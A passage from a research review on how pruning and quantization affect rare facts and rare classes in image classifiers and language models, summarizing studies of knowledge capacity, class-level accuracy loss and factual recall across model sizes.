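Allen-Zhu and Li also quantized their trained models using GPTQ, a common method that adjusts weights to make up for earlier rounding errors. They calibrated it on the biographies of 1,000 people. Storing the weights in 8 bits made no noticeable difference, even to models that held 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. With 4-bit weights, the peak fell to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter, about 35% of the original.

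The models still had enough capacity, since a 4-bit weight can in principle hold up to 4 bits of information, twice what they had stored. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) shows this more directly with the same kind of biographies and smaller models. One model with about 25 million parameters stored 1.72 bits per parameter at full precision. After 4-bit quantization by any of four methods, it kept between 0.12 and 0.17, and with fewer bits per weight it kept nothing measurable. But a model of that size trained with 4-bit weights from the start stored 1.0 bits per parameter, and 1.2 with a better schedule for the size of the training steps.

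They gave every model more facts than it could store, so each was full when they rounded it. This may be why their 4-bit figures after training are well below Allen-Zhu and Li's 0.7. Either way, a model stores far more at a given number of bits per weight when it learns under that limit than when the limit is imposed after training. Like the earlier theories, the knapsack theory covers only learning, so it doesn't predict which facts a large model loses to quantization.

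Neither paper can show whether the facts with few repetitions suffered more, because within each training run every person appeared equally often. Allen-Zhu and Li quantized models from both the 1,000-repetition and the 100-repetition runs, but comparing the two sets wouldn't settle the question, because they also differ in how long they trained and how full they are. Paudel and Sheshappanavar usually used 1,000 repetitions.

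Things other than rarity also seem to affect what rounding destroys. Allen-Zhu and Li used a second invented dataset in which they could vary the facts themselves, with every fact repeated 1,000 times. Rounding to 4 bits did much more damage when the answers were long or came from a large set of possibilities.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar found a stranger case in models trained with ternary weights, which can take only three values. These models learned many facts and then appeared to lose most of them late in training. Almost all of the drop in measured bits came from one detail, the month of birth, which the models had never learned. They became very overconfident about it, and the scoring formula subtracts bits for confident wrong answers. Their other predictions were unchanged. When the researchers made the month predictable from the person's first name, the drop disappeared. A large fall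 in measured bits therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has forgotten many facts, and rarity did not cause the fall in this case.

The missing experiment is to quantize one model trained on both frequent and rare people, and to compare how much it retains about each group. Suitable models already exist. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's training mixtures, 100,000 people appeared 100 times each, while another 1,000 took up seven eighths of the text, or about 70,000 appearances each. The 100 frequency groups that Gu and colleagues used would give a finer scale. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) describes models trained on 10,000 biographies, some repeated ten times more than the rest, to test whether frequency affects how well researchers can delete facts on purpose. Quantizing such a model instead of deleting facts from it would test the second claim directly. If retention fell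 steadily as frequency fell, rarity itself would make facts more fragile, since nothing else distinguishes these people. If retention were the same in every group, the losses of rare knowledge that people notice in real models would need another explanation, such as the greater complexity of rare material.

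## Rare classes in pruned image classifiers

The claim that compression harms performance on rare cases most began with image classifiers. These are easier to study than language models because researchers can count the training images in each class and the networks are small enough to train dozens of times. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) asked in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* whether the small loss of accuracy from compression is spread evenly across all images or concentrated in a few.

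### Images that changed labels

They used three datasets, the largest of which was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks at each level of sparsity, starting from different random weights and gradually removing the smallest weights during training. They trained another 30 without pruning.

The researchers counted a test image as affected if the most common label among the unpruned networks differed from the most common label among the pruned ones, regardless of which label was correct. For example, if 18 of the 30 unpruned networks call a photo a bassinet and 12 call it a cradle, while 13 pruned networks call it a bassinet and 17 call it a cradle, the photo is affected, even though only five fewer networks chose bassinet. The researchers also tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall accuracy.

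| ImageNet networks | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Affected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights (dynamic range) | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
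| 8-bit weights (fixed point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Pruning 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by only 4 points, but it changed the relative accuracy of 637 classes. Some classes gained compared with the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain, so the losses were concentrated in fewer classes than the gains.

Part of this is noise, because the test for each class has a 5% false alarm rate, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes should seem to change even if none did. Going from 32-bit to 16-bit weights barely alters a network, yet 58 classes seemed to change and 2,019 images were affected. By that standard, pruning 30% of the weights had little or no effect. The results for pruning 70% and 90% are well above the noise.

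Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which were affected. The participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. They found several objects in 59% of the affected images and 40% of the others. The biggest difference was in the share of images that required a choice between similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, which was 44% of the affected images and 9% of the others. Blur and other corruption were equally common in both groups.

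Unpruned networks also did badly on the affected images, getting 40% right compared with 77% of all test images. The way the images were selected partly explains this, because a small shift in the vote can change the winner only when the vote is already close.

Rarity is not one of these properties. ImageNet has a similar number of training photos for most classes, and CIFAR-10, the second dataset, has the same number for each of its ten classes. The evidence about frequency comes from the third dataset, a collection of celebrity faces.

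### Blond men and other rare groups

In a follow-up titled *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell whether the person in a photo was blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training photos and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%.

The paper emphasizes false positives, meaning people who aren't blond but whom the network labels blond. The false positive rate rose by 6% for women and by 50% for men, though the rate for men was very low to begin with and went from 0.93% to about 1.4%. Men who aren't blond are a common group in this dataset, so this isn't an example of a network losing a rare class.

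The rare group is blond men, and their results follow from the rates at which the networks missed blond people:

| | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training photos | 14% | 0.85% |
| Recognized before pruning | 80.9% | 37.4% |
| Recognized after pruning | 73.2% | 32.1% |
| Fall in percentage points | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Retention | 90% | 86% |

Pruning reduced the networks' accuracy by more percentage points for blond women than for blond men, but the networks kept a smaller share of their original accuracy for blond men. The second measure suggests that the rare group, blond men, suffers more, though the difference is modest. Most of the accuracy gap between the two groups existed before pruning. The difference was clearer for age, with the error rate rising by 36% for older people, whom the dataset under-represents, and by 21% for younger people.

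Quantization did less harm than pruning in both studies. On the face task, storing weights in 8 bits changed the most common label for about 410 test photos, while pruning 90% of the weights changed it for 3,229. But the pruning was more severe, since it left a tenth of the weights, while going from 32 bits to 8 cuts storage to a quarter. Pruning 70% is a closer match, and on ImageNet it still affected two to three times as many classes as 8-bit quantization did. Neither study tested 4 bits, the level at which Allen-Zhu and Li's language models lost much of their knowledge.

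The pruned networks also kept training while they lost weights, so learning common images could use up the remaining capacity needed for rare ones. The quantized networks were not trained after quantization. The pruning results therefore combine the effects of learning with less capacity and of damaging what a network has already learned, and only the quantization results isolate the effect of damage.

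### Slopes and margins

Theories about learning a long tail, such as Feldman's, don't explain why altering a finished network would hurt some groups more than others. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer an explanation that does. They prove a limit on how much a group's loss can rise:

increase in loss for group *a* ≤ *G*ₐ*d* + ½*H*ₐ*d*² + terms of order *d*³

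*d* is the distance that pruning moves the weights. *G*ₐ, the gradient norm, is how steeply the group's loss changes when the weights start to move, and *H*ₐ, the greatest curvature, is how fast that slope can increase. All groups share one network, so *d* is the same for each, and any differences in the limit between groups must come from *G* and *H*.

Small groups tend to have steeper slopes because training settles when the pulls of all the examples on the weights cancel out. If one group has 9,000 photos and the other has 1,000, the pulls cancel only if the average pull per photo is nine times as strong in the smaller group, which makes *G* nine times as large for that group.

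The curvature depends partly on how uncertain the network is. With two classes, one factor is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the network gives to one of them. This factor is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Groups with many examples the network is unsure about are therefore more vulnerable to pruning, like the answers with small margins in the earlier rounding example.

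Tran and colleagues tested the idea on UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photos, by training networks to classify ethnicity. White people made up 42% of the photos, and a group labelled "Others" made up 7%. Before pruning, the networks were less accurate on "Others", and the group had a larger gradient norm. Heavier pruning sharply reduced accuracy for "Others", while accuracy for white people held steady or rose.

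The formula gives only an upper limit, so a group with a large gradient may be harmed more, but not necessarily. It is also most informative for small changes to the weights, and removing 90% of them is a large change. If a network fits all its training photos almost perfectly, the gradients are close to zero for every group, and the argument from group size predicts little difference between groups.

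In one of Tran and colleagues' tests, which used a small network, the accuracy gap between the best and worst age groups narrowed rather than widened, from 17.9 points at 30% pruning to 13.4 at 90%. Penalizing unequal losses during retraining cut the gap at 90% pruning to 5 points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%.

### Rare diseases

Class frequencies vary more widely in medical images. *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (Holste, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used two collections of chest X-rays in which some findings had fewer than 100 training images and others more than 70,000. The researchers trained 30 networks on each collection, then set the smallest weights to zero without retraining. This directly tests whether compressing a trained model makes it lose rare classes first.

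The measure of performance was average precision, which is high when a network ranks the X-rays that show a disease above those that don't. The average across all diseases didn't fall significantly until 60–65% of the weights had been removed. Rarer diseases tended to lose a fifth of their original score after fewer weights had been removed than common ones did. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency and the share of weights removed when it reached that loss was 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that diseases reached it exactly in order of rarity, rarest first.

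*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, September 2026) extended this work to four pruning methods, two network designs and a second kind of image, close-up photographs of skin lesions. The most common class had 507 times as many training images as the rarest in the X-ray data, and 54 times as many in the skin data. Performance on rarer classes generally deteriorated earlier and further with all four methods. There were exceptions, and a few can considerably change a correlation across only eight classes of skin lesion.

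The methods differed in which weights they kept:

- L1 pruning keeps the largest weights. It did well at low sparsity and then collapsed abruptly.
- SNIP keeps the weights that most affect the training loss, and its accuracy declined the most gradually.
- GraSP keeps the weights that help the network go on learning. Accuracy dropped at once and then fell slowly.
- Random pruning ruined the networks even at low sparsity.

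Khalid and colleagues conclude that pruning methods that use gradients to choose weights, such as SNIP and GraSP, protect rare classes better under heavy pruning. But they applied SNIP and GraSP before training the networks on medical images, so those networks learned the task with the remaining weights. They applied L1 and random pruning to networks that were already trained and got no further training. SNIP's advantage may come from the training after pruning rather than from its choice of weights, as Khalid and colleagues partly acknowledge. The two setups also show that rare classes did worse both when networks learned with fewer weights and when they lost weights after training.

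Average precision exaggerates the pattern in both X-ray studies, because a network that ranks images at random scores roughly the class's share of the images. In one of the X-ray test sets, 38% of images show no disease and 0.26% show a calcified aorta. If average precision were 60% for both classes before pruning, a network that lost all its skill would keep 63% of its score on the first and less than 1% on the second. The measure therefore creates some correlation with frequency by itself, especially at 95% sparsity, where L1 and random pruning leave little skill. The point at which a class first loses a fifth of its score is less affected, except for the most common classes.

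Khalid and colleagues suggest that pruning easily damages a network's ability to recognize rare diseases because the network represents them with less redundancy. A network trained on thousands of examples of a disease may have learned several independent ways to recognize it. Suppose pruning destroys each way with a probability of one half. The network would then lose a disease it can recognize in five ways one time in 32, and a disease it can recognize in only one way half the time. This explanation is a hypothesis, since they didn't measure redundancy. Researchers could test it by disabling parts of a network one by one and counting how many they can disable before accuracy on each disease drops.

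### Rare or just difficult

A rare disease may also be hard to see. Holste and colleagues looked at the 5% of X-rays on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed most. The five rarest classes were 3 to 15 times as common among these X-rays as among the rest, but images with four or more diseases were also 3.2 times as common. Radiologists rated these X-rays as somewhat harder to diagnose and lower in quality, but they rated only 240 images, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

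Pruning can harm difficult classes more than others even when they are not rare. In *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, Good, Lin and colleagues (2022) pruned networks trained on datasets with about the same number of images in each class. Heavy pruning made the weaker classes fall further behind relative to overall accuracy, while light pruning tended to narrow the gaps.

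Rare classes might therefore suffer only because they start out weak. In *Prune Responsibly*, Paganini (2020) tried to separate the effect of rarity from that of low initial accuracy, using 120,906 pruned classifiers. Paganini predicted each class's accuracy after pruning from its share of the training images and their complexity, holding constant its accuracy before pruning, the sparsity, the dataset and the pruning method. Rare classes and complex classes both did worse than otherwise similar ones. This is some of the better evidence that rarity itself matters. However, Paganini measured complexity by how varied the pixel values were, which is a poor guide to whether a tumour is faint or a label is wrong.

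Paganini also found an example of damage that class averages would miss. Pruning a network that reads handwritten digits down to about 800 weights cut its accuracy from 97% to 78%. On one person's handwriting, accuracy fell from 100% to 47.7%. Accuracy tended to fall more on slanted digits, while the average drop was similar across the three groups of writers in the test.

A cleaner approach is to change how often images appear without changing the images. Tran and colleagues duplicated one group's photos up to 20 times. With enough copies, that group's gradient norm fell below those of the other groups, as their theory predicts. But they did not report whether the duplicated group then lost less accuracy under pruning.

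D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, built a dataset that would suit such a test, though they didn't prune their networks. They picked images at random to appear only once or twice, so that the rare images were no harder than the common ones, and gave wrong labels to a fifth of the dataset. After ordinary training, the networks had similarly low confidence in the given labels of rare and mislabelled images. When the researchers added flipped and cropped copies of the images, the networks learned the rare ones faster but not the mislabelled ones. So low confidence alone can't distinguish a rare image from a mislabelled one, and *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) notes the same problem with counting how often a network forgets an example during training.

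### Losses that help and losses that can be repaired

Pruning can improve a network if mislabelled images are among the first that the network stops fitting. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) gave random wrong labels to 15%, 30% or 60% of the training images in CIFAR-10. At the best level of sparsity, pruning reduced the test error of one network design by 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 percentage points respectively. The pruned networks fitted the correctly labelled images much better than the mislabelled ones, whereas the unpruned networks fitted both almost equally well.

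The method alternates pruning with retraining, but training narrower networks from the start had a similar effect, so the benefit seems to come from learning with limited capacity. The same limit could also keep a network from learning valid but unusual images, which look much like errors during training.

Jin and colleagues argue that this kind of harm appears only at fairly high sparsity. At lower sparsity, the training images with the largest early errors improved the most. On datasets without added errors, unpruned networks trained for equally long did at least as well as pruned ones, so the extra training explains the gain. They measured these effects on training images and didn't test whether rare classes lost accuracy on new images.

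Some pruning damage has little to do with how much a network can store. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) studied a small network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, most of them attacks. Pruning 80% of the weights in every layer halved a score that counts each type equally, from 0.542 to 0.271, and badly hurt performance on 17 types. The first layer had only 192 weights, and pruning left 38. When Biswas left that layer intact and pruned the others by 80%, the score fell by just 0.013.

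Biswas also repaired the damaged network without changing any weights. Like many image classifiers, it rescales its internal signals using averages recorded during training, and pruning had made some of those averages wrong. Recomputing them reduced the loss from 0.271 to 0.039, so most of what the network had learned was still there. The medical networks may have collapsed abruptly under L1 pruning for a similar reason, since they also rely on recorded averages and were not retrained. If so, recomputing the averages might restore their ability to recognise some of the rare diseases they seemed to have lost.

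## Facts and skills in smaller language models

Unlike an image classifier, a language model does many jobs, and it may lose some abilities while keeping others. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) compared two of these abilities: recalling facts from pretraining and using information in the prompt.

### Answers from memory and answers from the prompt

The main tests used OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, which are now old. The researchers pruned them with SparseGPT, which removes weights one layer at a time and adjusts the rest so that the layer's output on some sample text changes as little as possible. The models got no further training, so any losses came from damage to a finished model.

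The tasks relied on memory to different degrees:

- Closed-book questions give the model no help, so it has to remember the answer.
- Open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The model can read it there or remember it.
- Overriding questions come with a passage that gives a made-up answer. The model gets credit only for repeating that answer, so remembering the true one doesn't help.
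- In function learning, the prompt shows 32 examples, each with four whole numbers and a label, and the model has to label a new set of numbers. A program generates a new labelling rule for each prompt, so the model can't have memorized it.

For each task, Jin and colleagues found the highest sparsity at which the average accuracy of four models stayed within 5% of its original value. The 5% is relative, so an accuracy of 60% could fall to 57%.

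| Task | Where the answer comes from | Highest sparsity within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions (two sets) | Memory | 30% and 40% |
| Open-book questions (two sets) | Passage or memory | 50% and 60% |
| Overriding questions | Passage | 70% |
| Function learning (three kinds of rule) | Examples in the prompt | 60%, 60% and 70% |

Perplexity was a poor indicator of the early loss of facts. At 40% sparsity, which was beyond the limit for one of the closed-book sets, the perplexity of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model had risen only from 6.6 to 7.1.

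The order was the same with a simpler pruning method and with Pythia models, but the gap was narrower. Function learning held up only to 50% sparsity in both cases, and closed-book recall to 30% with the simpler method and 20% in Pythia.

Recall also declined first in models trained at smaller sizes, as it did in models that had weights removed after training. Replacing the 30-billion-parameter OPT model with the 13-billion one reduced accuracy on closed-book questions by more than 5%. On open-book questions, even the 6.7-billion-parameter model stayed within 5% of the largest model's accuracy.

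*The Cost of Compression* (Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023), another early study, found that knowledge scores fell rapidly once pruning removed more than half the weights. But it tested chat models on common-sense and yes-or-no questions, which don't separate recall from other abilities as cleanly.

The two studies also differ on which parts of a model matter most. Jin and colleagues found that recall suffered more from pruning feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, than from pruning attention layers, which move information between tokens. Namburi and colleagues found the reverse in chat models at moderate sparsity. Their different tests may explain this.

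The 5% rule makes function learning look more robust than it is. Two of the three kinds of function have only two possible labels, so guessing gets half of them right. A fall in accuracy from 70% to 66.5% is a 5% relative drop, but it removes 3.5 of the 20 points the model had above guessing, or about a sixth of its skill. On closed-book questions, where guessing hardly ever works, a 5% drop removes about 5% of the skill. When Jin and colleagues made one function harder by using eight numbers instead of four, models tolerated 80% sparsity, but this may just be because their accuracy started closer to 50% and had less room to fall.

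Guessing doesn't help a model answer overriding questions, but forgetting the true answer might. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model improved by 9.7% on these questions after pruning, possibly because a weaker memory of the true answer interfered less with using the passage. Neither guessing nor forgetting helps with the open-book questions, which also tolerated more pruning than the closed-book ones. So the difference between recall and reading is probably real, but smaller than the gap between 30% and 70% suggests.

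Jin and colleagues compared two kinds of ability, though, and didn't sort their questions by how often the facts appear in training data. Picking up information from earlier in a text helps with almost any text, while any one trivia fact helps with very few. Recall might fail first because facts take up a lot of capacity, because each fact is rare, or both.

### Seven tiers of factual questions

Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, divided into seven tiers of 200 to separate obscure facts from well-known ones. The paper tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on these questions. Most questions in the upper tiers came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or from records of computer scientists' publications. Each model's overall score was the average of its scores on the seven tiers.

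Scores rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and differences in size accounted for 91% of the variation between models. Halving a model's size therefore costs about 4.8 points on average. But the gain differed greatly between tiers:

| Tier | Example | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Norway | 7.2 |
| 2 | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14.4 |
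| 3 | The year of the Battle of Hastings | 27.5 |
| 4 | Computer scientist Peter Druschel's research field | 29.7 |
| 5 | The year that Eliot, Maine, was founded | 22.4 |
| 6 | Computer scientist Jeffrey Helt's research field | 7.7 |
| 7 | The country where Tadekho Hill is | 2.2 |

The gains are small at both ends because most models can already name the capital of Norway and hardly any can locate Tadekho Hill. The top tier can still lose a larger share of its score. A fall of 2.2 points from 8% leaves 73% of the score, while a fall of 7.2 points from 95% leaves 92%. Li adds that some correct answers in tier 7 are probably lucky guesses, which would hide part of the loss.

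The scores also depend more on how much a model can store than on how much it computes. Many of the larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Among these, the total number of parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores, and the number used per token accounted for 41%. In *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) point out that these percentages exaggerate the difference, because most of the models use similar numbers of parameters per token. The gap was much smaller when they compared how well each number could be predicted from a model's score.

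Their main criticisms concerned the first version of Li's paper. The code rounded negative tier scores up to zero, although the paper said it didn't, and 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Many asked about a person or place that shared its name with another. Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days. The figures above come from the revised version, which no longer penalizes wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions. Most of those were in the harder tiers, where a wrong official answer can easily make it look as if no model knows the fact.

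### Why newer models don't know more facts

Li used 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to test whether the Densing Law holds for factual knowledge. Other researchers had reported this trend, in which capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months.

In that comparison, scores rose by 14.9 points for each tenfold increase in size, or about 4.5 points (14.9 × log₁₀ 2) for each doubling. If newer models stored twice as many facts per parameter every 3.5 months, scores at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33.

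Reasoning scores rose much faster than scores for factual recall. At a fixed model size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month, and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, rose by 0.8. Scores on SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers, rose by only 0.03, though Li had SimpleQA results for just ten models. These benchmark scores came from the developers.

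Sturb and LawrenceC tested whether the flat trend in the first version would hold. They compared models only within the same company or model family, and left out the models Li had used to sort the questions. The estimate always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero.

Li's explanation is that a model can't derive an arbitrary fact from anything else it knows. General knowledge might narrow an institution's founding year to about 500 possibilities, but storing the right one still takes log₂ 500, or about 9, bits. Storing a thousand founding years this way takes 9,000 bits, and better reasoning doesn't reduce that. At Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter, this requires at least 4,500 parameters.

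Skills differ from facts because one procedure can give many answers. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Storing the sum of each pair, at 11 bits apiece, would take 11 million bits, but the method children learn at school gives all the sums and fits in a few lines. Better training might help a model find a more compact version of the method, and then it could do the same sums with fewer parameters.

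Jin and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results. Recalling more facts should require more parameters, but a small set of weights may be enough to learn from examples in the prompt, whatever the task. Badhe and colleagues describe related work by Barron and White, in which models with limited capacity learned rules at the expense of facts, while larger models memorized more facts and became worse at extending the rules.

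Li also compared 30 pairs of models in which one reasoned before answering and the other did not. Reasoning added 2.3 points on average. It helped most in tiers 3 and 4 and made no difference in tier 7, as one would expect if reasoning helps models retrieve stored facts but can't supply facts they never stored.

The flat trend is weaker evidence that small models couldn't hold more facts. If newer models need fewer parameters for reasoning, they could in principle use the freed parameters to store facts, but developers may not have trained them to. A commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's article doubted that training models on very obscure knowledge is worthwhile.

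The scores could also understate some progress, because Li counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored 21.5 points lower overall. Li thinks it could probably have answered many of those questions correctly. Neither model is among the open models in the trend, but if those also began to decline more questions, their knowledge may have grown more than their scores.

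A small model can lack a skill even when that skill can be stored compactly. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the rare tasks that small models failed to learn had simple rules. To check whether updates from common text caused these failures, the researchers compared how different tokens changed the weights involved in one of the tasks. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from common text often pushed these weights in a direction that affected the task. In a model with 1 billion parameters, there was almost no such interference.

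They argue that more data wouldn't fully solve the problem. A standard formula for a model's average loss is

loss = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data and the other letters are constants. With unlimited data the last term disappears, but *A*/*N*ᵅ stays. At the published value of *a* = 0.46, halving the number of parameters makes that term 38% larger. A large model trained on limited data can therefore reach a loss that a small one never would. Huang and colleagues concede that the formula may not hold for unlimited data.

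Facts and skills need different amounts of capacity, but small models can lack rare facts and rare skills alike. The skills that Jin and colleagues tested survived heavy pruning, but the models had probably also used those skills very often in training.

### What the tiers build in

Li's tiers measure rarity only indirectly. Li chose questions with a range of popularity in mind, but sorted them by which of six "landmark" models answered them correctly. Five are open models with 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and about 1,000 billion parameters, and the sixth is Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size Google hasn't disclosed. A question is in tier 4, for example, if the 235-billion-parameter model answers it correctly and the 32-billion one doesn't. Tier 7 contains the questions that all six get wrong. Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller landmark model got them right and a larger one got them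 wrong.

Small models therefore miss the upper tiers partly because of how the tiers are defined. The rule also put the Battle of Hastings in tier 3, although 1066 is one of the most famous dates in English history.

Even the overall slope partly follows from the sorting rule. Under that rule, the smallest landmark model gets all of tier 1 right and nothing else, so it scores 1/7, or 14%. The trillion-parameter model gets tiers 1 to 5 right and scores 5/7, or 71%. That is a rise of 57 points over a roughly 2,000-fold increase in size, or about 17 points per tenfold increase, which is close to the 15.9 Li measured across all 93 models.

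Size predicts how far up the tiers a model gets, whichever company made it. The other 88 models fell near the same line, even though they came from many different companies and the questions had been sorted with mostly Qwen models. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from its score, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5.

But this doesn't show that rarity sets the order. If Li had sorted maths problems by the smallest landmark model that could solve them, scores could have risen in the same way, with hard problems in the upper tiers. To show that small models lack rare facts in particular, researchers need a measure of rarity that doesn't come from the models.

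### Frequency measured independently

The most direct way to measure how often something appears in training data is to count the documents that mention it. Kandpal and colleagues, cited in *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), found that models answered questions more accurately when more of their training documents mentioned the people or things involved. Researchers can't count documents for most models because developers keep the training data private, so they use citations or page views to estimate how often people write about something.

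Li compared these measures with the share of models that answered each question correctly. On questions about computer scientists with fewer than 100 citations, models got 7% of the credit on average, compared with 59% for those with at least 10,000. Citations and a related measure of a researcher's output together explained only about 35% of the variation. For 78 questions about places and institutions, the correlation with Wikipedia page views was 0.77, so page views explained about 60% of the variation.

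These averages combine large and small models, so they show that models know less about obscure subjects, but not that small models miss those subjects first. The tiers can help test this, because a question's tier reflects the size of model needed to answer it, and citation counts don't depend on any model. The median researcher had 6,859 citations in tier 3 and 325 in tier 7. This supports the prediction, although Li had picked researchers by citation count to fill particular tiers and then moved or dropped those whose results didn't match, which could have strengthened the pattern.

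Some facts about famous subjects are obscure. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got 73% of names right but only 47% of founding dates. For those with articles in five or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. People often mention a well-known bridge without giving the year it opened. Models did better on the founding years of academic journals than the journals' prominence would predict, and worse on those of towns. Page views measure a subject's popularity, which is only a rough guide to how often a particular fact about it appears in a model's training data.

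Smith and colleagues measured the effects of size and frequency together, without using models to define rarity. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. As a measure of frequency, they counted the works on each topic in a scholarly database, which ranged from about 1.2 million on climate change to 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

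quality = *σ*(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation. It makes these predictions for a common and a rare topic:

| Works on the topic | Quality with 100 billion parameters | Quality with 10 billion | Points lost | Share kept |
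|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 28% | 35 | 44% |
| 100 | 21% | 6% | 15 | 27% |

The smaller model loses more points on the common topic but a larger share of its score on the rare one. However, this pattern follows from the curve that Smith and colleagues chose. Their formula has no term that would let model size matter more or less for rare topics, so a good fit doesn't test whether size matters differently for them.

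According to the formula, halving a model's size does as much harm as switching to a topic with about a ninth as many works. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, halving a model's size only about doubled how often a fact had to appear for the model to begin learning it. These figures needn't conflict, because new works on a topic mostly add new facts, so a topic with nine times as many works doesn't mention each fact nine times as often.

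Smith and colleagues' most direct evidence, which doesn't depend on the curve, is how often the real references that models produced had been cited. The median was 2,419 citations for references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 806 for those from the 405-billion version. Across ten models, the larger ones generally recalled less-cited papers. Part of the difference may arise because larger models give more correct references on niche topics, where even the best-known papers have few citations, but that would still mean they recalled rarer material.

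When small models failed, they often repeated something common. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 produced 215 references, but only 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine references on political science were to the same well-known book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different dates.

Smith and colleagues explain the pattern with the idea, also used by Liu, that a model represents more concepts than it has room to keep separate. Each concept is a direction in a space with *N* dimensions, and two random directions overlap by about 1/√*N*. The typical overlap is 0.01 with 10,000 dimensions and 0.02 with 2,500. They assume that frequent concepts have a stronger signal and that the model recalls a concept only if its signal exceeds the interference from the others. If the typical overlap is the threshold, the larger model would recall a fact with a signal of 0.015 but the smaller one would not,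 while both would recall a common fact with a signal of 0.1.

Unlike Feldman's theory or the theory of discrete skills, this account implies that the rare facts a model knows should tend to have smaller margins above the threshold than common ones. If rounding the weights adds interference, it should therefore erase the rare facts first. Smith and colleagues didn't test compressed models, and they say their data are consistent with the account but don't rule out others.

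## Popular and obscure facts after quantization and pruning

Smith and colleagues' account implies that rare facts have smaller margins. If so, rounding a finished model's weights should erase those facts first. Several researchers have tested this directly by asking a model about well-known and obscure subjects before and after compressing it, and their results conflict.

### Facts lost at 3 bits

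In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied four quantization methods, at 3 or 4 bits, to models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took their factual questions from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that measures the popularity of each question's subject by Wikipedia page views.

They sorted the questions into eight groups by the popularity of their subjects. In a 3-bit version of the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, accuracy fell most, by more than 10% (apparently percentage points), for subjects with between about 630 and 63,000 page views. It fell least for the most obscure and most famous subjects. In the other models, too, accuracy usually fell less for obscure subjects.

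The groups at the two extremes contain only 112 and 133 questions. The range that lost the most points contains half of all the questions, and only 6% of questions concern more popular subjects, so it sits towards the popular end of the dataset rather than in the middle. The more popular half therefore mostly lost more points than the less popular half, except for the most famous subjects.

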